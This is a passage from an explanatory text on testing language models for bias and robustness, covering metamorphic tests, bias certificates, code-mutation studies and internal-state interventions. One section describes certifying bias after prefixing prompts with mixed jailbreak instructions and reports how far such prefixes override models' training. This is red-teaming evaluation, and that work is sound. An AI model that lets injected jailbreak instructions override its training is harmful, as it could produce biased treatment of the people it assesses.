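$$R\big(f(x),\,f(T(x))\big)\quad\text{for every prompt } x.$$

Software engineers have long tested such properties when they don't know the right output, and they call this *metamorphic testing*. In the division program from the earlier section, doubling both numbers must leave the quotient unchanged and double the remainder. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3 with remainder 2, and dividing 34 by 10 gives 3 with remainder 4. A tester can check this relation on numbers with hundreds of digits without knowing the right quotient. If the relation fails, at least one output is wrong, but both may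 be wrong even if it holds. For example, a program that always returned 0 for both the quotient and the remainder would pass every such test.

A language model can pass a test for racial bias by rejecting everyone. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, whether universities should admit fictional applicants. The model accepted 62% of applicants with White-sounding names and 50% of those with Black-sounding names, although their qualifications were the same. When they added a sentence saying that affirmative action should have no bearing on the decision, the measured bias fell to zero because the model rejected every applicant.

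Some relational properties can be proved. If a program deletes the name before the application reaches the model, two applications that differ only in the name produce the same prompt, so the model's answers to both have the same distribution. The proof doesn't require looking at the weights.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) describes a test of how first names and the order of CVs affected the choices of 22 models between pairs of CVs that matched the same profession. A company that asked a model about every pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities could also prove that order had no effect on the result.

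### Certificates for counterfactual bias

When the name or gender has to stay in the prompt, testers can estimate how often a relational property holds. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu et al., 2025) describes a test in which each trial uses a set of prompts. For example, the model continues the sentence "Desktop automation refers to software programming", once about a man in that profession and once about a woman. An oracle compares the two answers and marks the pair biased or unbiased. The method uses 50 trials to compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability that a pair is unbiased.

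All 50 trials use the same sentence with different text in front of it. In one version of the test, this text is a random string of tokens. In another, it's a random mixture of jailbreak instructions with a few tokens altered. A third version adds random noise to the numbers that represent a jailbreak inside the model, so it requires access to those numbers. Chaudhary and colleagues produced certificates for 250 sentences about professions, comparing men and women, and for 48 stereotypes, comparing Black and White people. The table gives the average limits for the sentences about professions.

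| Model | Unbiased with nothing in front | Unbiased after random tokens | Unbiased after mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

These models are now old, but the results show how much the prompt distribution matters. Without a jailbreak, all five models looked almost free of bias. The best possible interval with 50 trials is 93% to 100%, which the formula gives when every pair is unbiased. Each of the 250 certificates also has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so about a dozen may be wrong.

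The certificates depend heavily on the oracle, which agreed with people's judgments of bias in only 76% of cases. It also accepted refusals, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect certificate. Because the jailbreaks contain instructions that encourage bias, the last column mainly measures how easily such instructions override a model's training, which is of little use to a recruiter who sends ordinary applications.

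Chaudhary and colleagues had Claude write a similar test in Lumos, the prompt-sampling language described earlier. In each of 1,000 trials, the model completes "I love my work because" for a male engineer and for a female engineer, and a judge compares the answers. If every pair passed, the lower limit on the pass rate would be 99.6% instead of 93%, but the result would still depend on the judge.

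### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

Code is well suited to metamorphic testing, because people can rewrite a program in ways that leave its output unchanged. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked nine models to predict the output of Python programs. They then changed each program by renaming a variable, reversing a comparison, swapping the two branches of an if-else statement, rewriting a for loop as a while loop, or moving the last one or two passes of a loop to after the loop ("unrolling"). They made at most two versions of each program for each kind of change and checked that each version still passed the original tests. Most of the models could try again after a wrong answer, with a limit of five rounds and five minutes.

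One program starts with a set containing only the number 1, adds numbers until the set has *n* members, and returns their sum. For *n* = 1 the loop never runs, so the answer is 1. SemCoder, a model trained for code, got this right immediately, and Qwen2.5-Coder got it right after feedback. When Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed the variable `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, neither model found the answer.

The table shows the share of 479 programs from programming contests for which four of the models predicted the output correctly.

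| Model | Original | Variable renamed | Branches swapped | Loop unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 62.4% | 40.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 76.6% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 78.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 68.1% | 71.4% | 29.6% |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile, with score drops of up to 70 percentage points, but the largest drops may be misleading. After loop unrolling, each of the nine models kept between 24% and 33% of its original score, whether that score was 33% or 100%. This would happen if only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be unrolled and the rest counted as failures. The paper doesn't report how many programs each change could be applied to. The improvement after renaming may also be an artefact, if a program counted as solved when a model got either of its two renamed versions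 right.

GPT-5.2 solved 98.5% of the programs in the renaming test, so nearly all of them must have had a renamed version. Missing versions therefore can't explain most of Gemini 3's fall from 100% to 68.1%. The contest problems date from before Gemini 3's release, so it may have learned some of the originals in training.

This test has a right answer for each prompt, so it measures accuracy and consistency together, unlike a test with names on job applications. Experts also read the models' explanations for the original programs. They judged that half of the correct answers from Mistral, one of the weaker models, were based on flawed reasoning, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

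### Comparing a changed answer with a repeated one

When a model samples its answers, a different answer after a name change may have nothing to do with the name. Suppose the ranking model recommends an interview 70% of the time when the applicant is called Connor and 60% of the time when the same applicant is called Lakesha. If we run each version once, the two answers differ with probability

$$0.7\times 0.4+0.3\times 0.6=0.46.$$

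But two runs for Connor differ 42% of the time and two runs for Lakesha differ 48% of the time, an average of 45%. In general, if the acceptance rates for two names are $p_A$ and $p_B$, runs with different names disagree only $(p_A-p_B)^2$ more often than repeated runs with the same name do on average. A gap of ten percentage points in acceptance rates, which could matter a great deal to applicants, therefore adds only one percentage point of disagreement.

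Comparing the two acceptance rates directly works much better. With about 350 runs for each name, a standard test would detect this gap four times out of five.

The bias certificates don't separate these effects either. If a jailbreak makes a model insult half of the people it writes about, regardless of gender, an oracle that looks for unequal treatment could reject half of the pairs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found that SemCoder solved 36.5% of the contest programs only in rewritten form, but the rewritten versions gave it up to ten more attempts at each program. If the model sampled its answers, it might also have solved some of these programs with repeated attempts at the original.

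Comparing with repeats isn't always enough to show that a specific detail, such as a patient's gender, affects the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave 919 medical exam questions to DeepSeek-R1. Changing the patient's gender changed the answer 14.9% of the time, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed it 14.1% of the time, a difference well within chance. The model seems to have been sensitive to wording in general.

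Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each deliberate change with a paraphrase that alters about as many tokens. On a question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of one model's answers, while those that altered 60% changed 14%.

Yang and colleagues used this method to repeat an earlier study of medical advice, which had changed the gender or writing style in descriptions of patients. In 14 of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, the answers varied more than they did when the same prompt was repeated. Only two of those 14 also showed more variation than paraphrases of the prompt did. To check that the method could detect a real effect, they changed the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time.

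Changing a detail in the input can have an unfair effect even if it alters no more decisions than a paraphrase does, because comparing the number of altered decisions ignores their direction. For example, replacing men's names with women's might change ten decisions in a hundred, all from acceptance to rejection, while paraphrasing changes five in each direction. Both alter 10% of decisions, but only the name change puts women at a disadvantage.

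Yang and colleagues measured direction in another experiment, in which models classified biographies as those of professors or nurses. When Qwen3-32B read a biography rewritten to be about a woman, its log-odds for "professor" fell by about 0.5. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse".) For an undecided model, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the model was usually so confident that the shift seldom affected its answer. The rewrite changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, so counting changed answers would have shown almost no effect.

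These methods compare rates over many runs, but an applicant wants to know about one decision. Suppose the model has rejected Lakesha, and she asks whether it would have accepted her as Connor. The simplest method, from Beckers (2026) in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, is to run the changed prompt afresh, which gives a 70% chance of acceptance. The method in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) instead reuses the random numbers from the original run. Those numbers would have produced a different decision only if they fell in the ten-point gap between the two acceptance rates. The model rejects Lakesha in 40% of runs, and the gap accounts for a quarter of those, so her chance of acceptance as Connor is 25%.

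Beckers argues that reusing the random numbers builds in a preference for answers close to the original one. This helps when people compare models using few samples, but it makes it harder to find a small change to a prompt that would have led to a very different answer. Reusing the numbers also requires access to the model's sampling software. Both methods give acceptance rates of 70% and 60%, so the dispute doesn't affect claims about rates. It does affect claims about what would have happened to Lakesha, because their correctness depends on how the counterfactual is interpreted.

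### What counts as changing only the name

Replacing "Connor" with "Lakesha" changes the race and gender the name suggests. It also changes how common the name is and possibly how many tokens it takes up. Yang and colleagues call such a change a *compound treatment*, a term from medical statistics, because it combines the change of interest with others. Testers can average the results over many names, but they still have to decide which names differ only in the respect they care about.

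Someone also has to judge which prompts the requirement should apply to, because no test can decide this. Chaudhary and colleagues restrict their certificates to prompts for which the person's group should make no difference. They exclude a question about preparing to become a parent, for example, because a good answer may depend on whether the person asking will be the one giving birth.

Deleting names provably makes a ranking independent of names, but not necessarily of race, because other details in a résumé can signal race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group, either from Howard or Morehouse, which have mostly Black students, or from Georgetown or Emory, which have mostly White students. The models' decisions still showed racial bias. They chose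 colleges with similar academic standing and locations, but acknowledge that a college signals more than race. If an employer considers some differences between the colleges relevant to the job, not every effect of the college would be unfair.

A result from one prompt may not hold for another, even when both concern the same applicants. Karvonen and Marks gave models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, short, simple hiring tasks with instructions not to discriminate, and found very little bias. When they added the details of a real company, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

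Bias also differs between models, so a claim that language models in general favour one group would be wrong for some of them. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) likewise found that models favoured female and Black applicants, and also that they penalized disabled ones. But Nguyen and Tan found that Gemma 2B favoured White applicants over Black ones.

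### Models with equal scores and different behaviour

Two models can be right equally often for different reasons. Suppose that in a company's old records, applicants who passed a coding test nearly always mentioned the programming language Python in their applications. One model learns to rank applicants by their test results, and another by whether they mention Python. Each model is correct on 90% of the old applications that the company set aside to evaluate them. The company then publishes a job advertisement asking all applicants to mention Python. The model that uses test results works as before, but the other can no longer tell applicants apart.

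A training method is *underspecified* if it can produce several models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently under other conditions. D'Amour and colleagues made the problem widely known in a 2022 paper, which showed that even changing the random starting point of training can cause such differences. The term refers to what the training data leave open, so it can apply even when the task is completely specified. For example, primes have an exact definition, but a model trained only on odd numbers may not learn how to classify even ones.

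More test questions of the same kind don't solve the problem. If every old applicant who mentioned Python had passed the test and nobody else had, the two models would give the same answers on any number of old applications. To distinguish them, a tester needs applicants who passed the test without mentioning Python, or who mentioned Python but failed.

Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, suggest identifying these cases before collecting any data. They worked with engineers at Siemens on a system that detects cooling faults in electric motors. A broken fan blade makes a motor vibrate and can also reduce the airflow that cools it, so a trained model might learn to report a cooling fault whenever it detects vibration. But some mechanical faults cause vibration without affecting the cooling. The engineers drew a diagram of what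 causes what and derived requirements from it. Two of these were that the training data must include motors that vibrate but have no cooling fault, and that the model must not detect cooling faults from vibration alone.

### Changing a model's internal states

To find out why a model gives an answer, researchers can change something inside it and see whether the answer changes. Such an *intervention* gives better evidence than the model's own explanation. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, models whose decisions differed by race or gender consistently gave neutral-sounding reasons for them.

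Nguyen and Tan looked for the part of Gemma 2B's internal state that carries information about race. At each layer, this model has a list of 2,048 numbers for each token. They took the list *H*(*t*) from the run for one applicant and replaced part of it with the corresponding part from another applicant's run, *H*(*s*):

$$H'=P^{\perp}H(t)+P\,H(s)$$

Here *P* picks out the part under study, a 500-dimensional space, and $P^{\perp}$ picks out everything else. A search program adjusted *P* to maximize how often replacing that part had the same effect on the decision as replacing the name in the prompt. The two effects matched for 85% of the admissions decisions at the best layer, but no more often than chance at many other places in the network.

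Nguyen and Tan then replaced this part of the state with its average over applicants of all races. Their measure of bias in admissions fell by 57%, and most of the change in acceptance rates came from accepting more Black and Latino applicants. In hiring, the same method reduced bias by 38%. Removing a random part of the same size made the model reject everyone, so a change in its decisions doesn't by itself show that an intervention targets the right part.

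Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three kinds of claim that researchers often mix up. Each needs stronger evidence than the one before:

| Claim about the hiring model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Its internal state contains information about race | A program can predict race from the state |
| Changing that part of the state changes decisions | Interventions on a set of applications |
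| Changing it would have changed this applicant's decision | An intervention on the same run, or a causal model of the network |

A model may represent race without using it in its decisions, so predicting race from the model's state doesn't show that race affects those decisions. Even a successful intervention doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism. Two explanations of a network can fit every intervention researchers have tried but imply different results for one they haven't. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

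Such findings carry over to some new conditions but not others. Intervening on the part of the model's internal state that Nguyen and Tan found using admissions decisions also reduced bias in hiring, by 63% on their measure. But when they presented the same kind of applicant information as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the intervention lowered the average acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the application stated the applicant's race, replacing the part lowered the measured bias considerably, but averaging the whole internal state lowered it almost as much. Nguyen and Tan conclude that the model may represent race differently after even small changes to the task.

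Karvonen and Marks had more success. They compared a model's average internal states for different races and genders on synthetic texts, and took the differences as directions that represent race and gender. Then, while the model read real résumés, they moved its state along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps in interview rates between groups usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The intervention also reduced the bias related to colleges, which they consider their best evidence that the models were responding to the race a college suggested and not just to its prestige.

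Nguyen and Tan changed one layer at the last token of the prompt in small models, while Karvonen and Marks changed every layer in much larger ones. Either difference might explain why one intervention carried over better than the other. Joshi and colleagues cite other failures of both kinds, including interventions that suppress a behaviour on the test prompts but not on new ones. So an intervention's success on one set of prompts is weak evidence that it will work on others, unless someone has tested it on several kinds of prompts.

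Researchers can also compare a model before and after part of its training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* reports that the demographic effects were weak in models trained only to predict text, and stronger after the further training that makes models helpful and safe. The further training moved the models' internal representation of disability towards lower chances of being hired, and their representations of being female or Black towards higher chances. This suggests that the further training is a cause, but it involves many examples and rewards, and the comparison doesn't show which were responsible.

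### The cause of one rejection

A name can cause a rejection even if changing it would not have changed the outcome. Suppose the company's hiring software rejects any applicant whose application the language model scores below 50. A second program then rejects any remaining applicants without an employee referral. Lakesha is well qualified but has no referral. The model gives her application 45 points, so the software rejects her. The model would have given the same application 60 points under the name Connor, but the second program would then have rejected it for lacking a referral.

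*Actual causation* is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome that it brought about. In a simplified version of a definition that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. Both the event and the outcome happened.
2. If the event had been different, and certain other facts had stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened.
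3. The event includes nothing unnecessary, so no part of it would meet the second condition alone.

The second program did not reject Lakesha, since the software had already done so. If we hold that fact fixed and change the name to Connor, the score rises to 60 and nothing rejects the application. Her name is therefore an actual cause of the rejection. The missing referral is not, because the model's score would have led to her rejection even with a referral.

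If a company changed only the names and compared the final decisions for people without referrals, it would find no effect, so it would have to compare the model's scores instead. But removing the name's effect would not have got Lakesha an interview, because the referral rule would still have applied to her. Asking what caused a failure can therefore lead to a different repair than asking what would have prevented it.

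The definition works well here because people wrote the two steps and know how they fit together. Similar methods can locate mistakes in ordinary code. In a talk at Dagstuhl, *Towards Assessing and Repairing LLM-Generated Code via Model Checking*, Orvalho (2026) described a method in which a model checker finds a failure and a search identifies a minimal set of statements that could account for it. A language model then uses this information to try to repair the code.

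Nobody has divided a language model's computation into steps with known meanings. To test whether "the model's belief about race" caused a rejection, researchers first have to decide which part of the internal state to treat as that belief, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the cause. If the model samples its answers, they also have to decide what the random draws would have been in the counterfactual case. Beckers disagrees with the earlier method on this question.

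### Claims about conditions nobody has tested

A change in the prompt distribution can make an estimated error rate useless, but a causal account can sometimes support a claim about new conditions. Heyn and colleagues start from a standard formula, which divides the probability of everything that happens into one factor for each cause-and-effect step:

$$p(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(X_i\mid \text{direct causes of }X_i)$$

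If new conditions change only one factor, the others carry over.

For the hiring model that uses only test results, skill affects the test result, and the test result affects the ranking. The model's accuracy depends on how skilled the applicants are, how well the test measures their skill and how the model uses the result. It doesn't depend on whether applicants mention Python. So if the advertisement changes only what people mention, we can conclude that the model will still be right 90% of the time without testing it on the new applications.

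That conclusion requires several assumptions that the original sample didn't. The account has to include everything that affects the ranking. If the model gives even a little weight to Python, the accuracy may change. The model also has to use test results in the same way when the applications look different. An assumption of this kind failed when Nguyen and Tan changed a paragraph to a list. And the advertisement must not change anything else. If it attracts less experienced people whose test results predict their skill less well, the model could become less accurate even if it gives Python no weight.

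A proof can replace some of these assumptions for a small network, as in the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues. A causal account of a large language model usually rests on experiments with a limited set of prompts, so its implications for other prompts are only as reliable as the assumption that the same mechanism operates there.

People can test some of the assumptions. The diagram for the Siemens motors implies that vibration is unrelated to the temperature of the surroundings. Heyn and colleagues suggest monitoring both while the system runs and raising an alarm if they become correlated, since the motors would then no longer work as the diagram assumes. Even if no alarm sounds, the diagram may be wrong in a way that this check can't detect.

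A causal account also helps testers choose what to test. If it implies that the format of an application doesn't affect the decision, a tester can reformat some old applications and compare the decisions. Nguyen and Tan needed thousands of artificial profiles and a search through many layers to find the part of Gemma's state that represents race, but rewriting a paragraph as a bulleted list was enough to show that the intervention didn't work everywhere.
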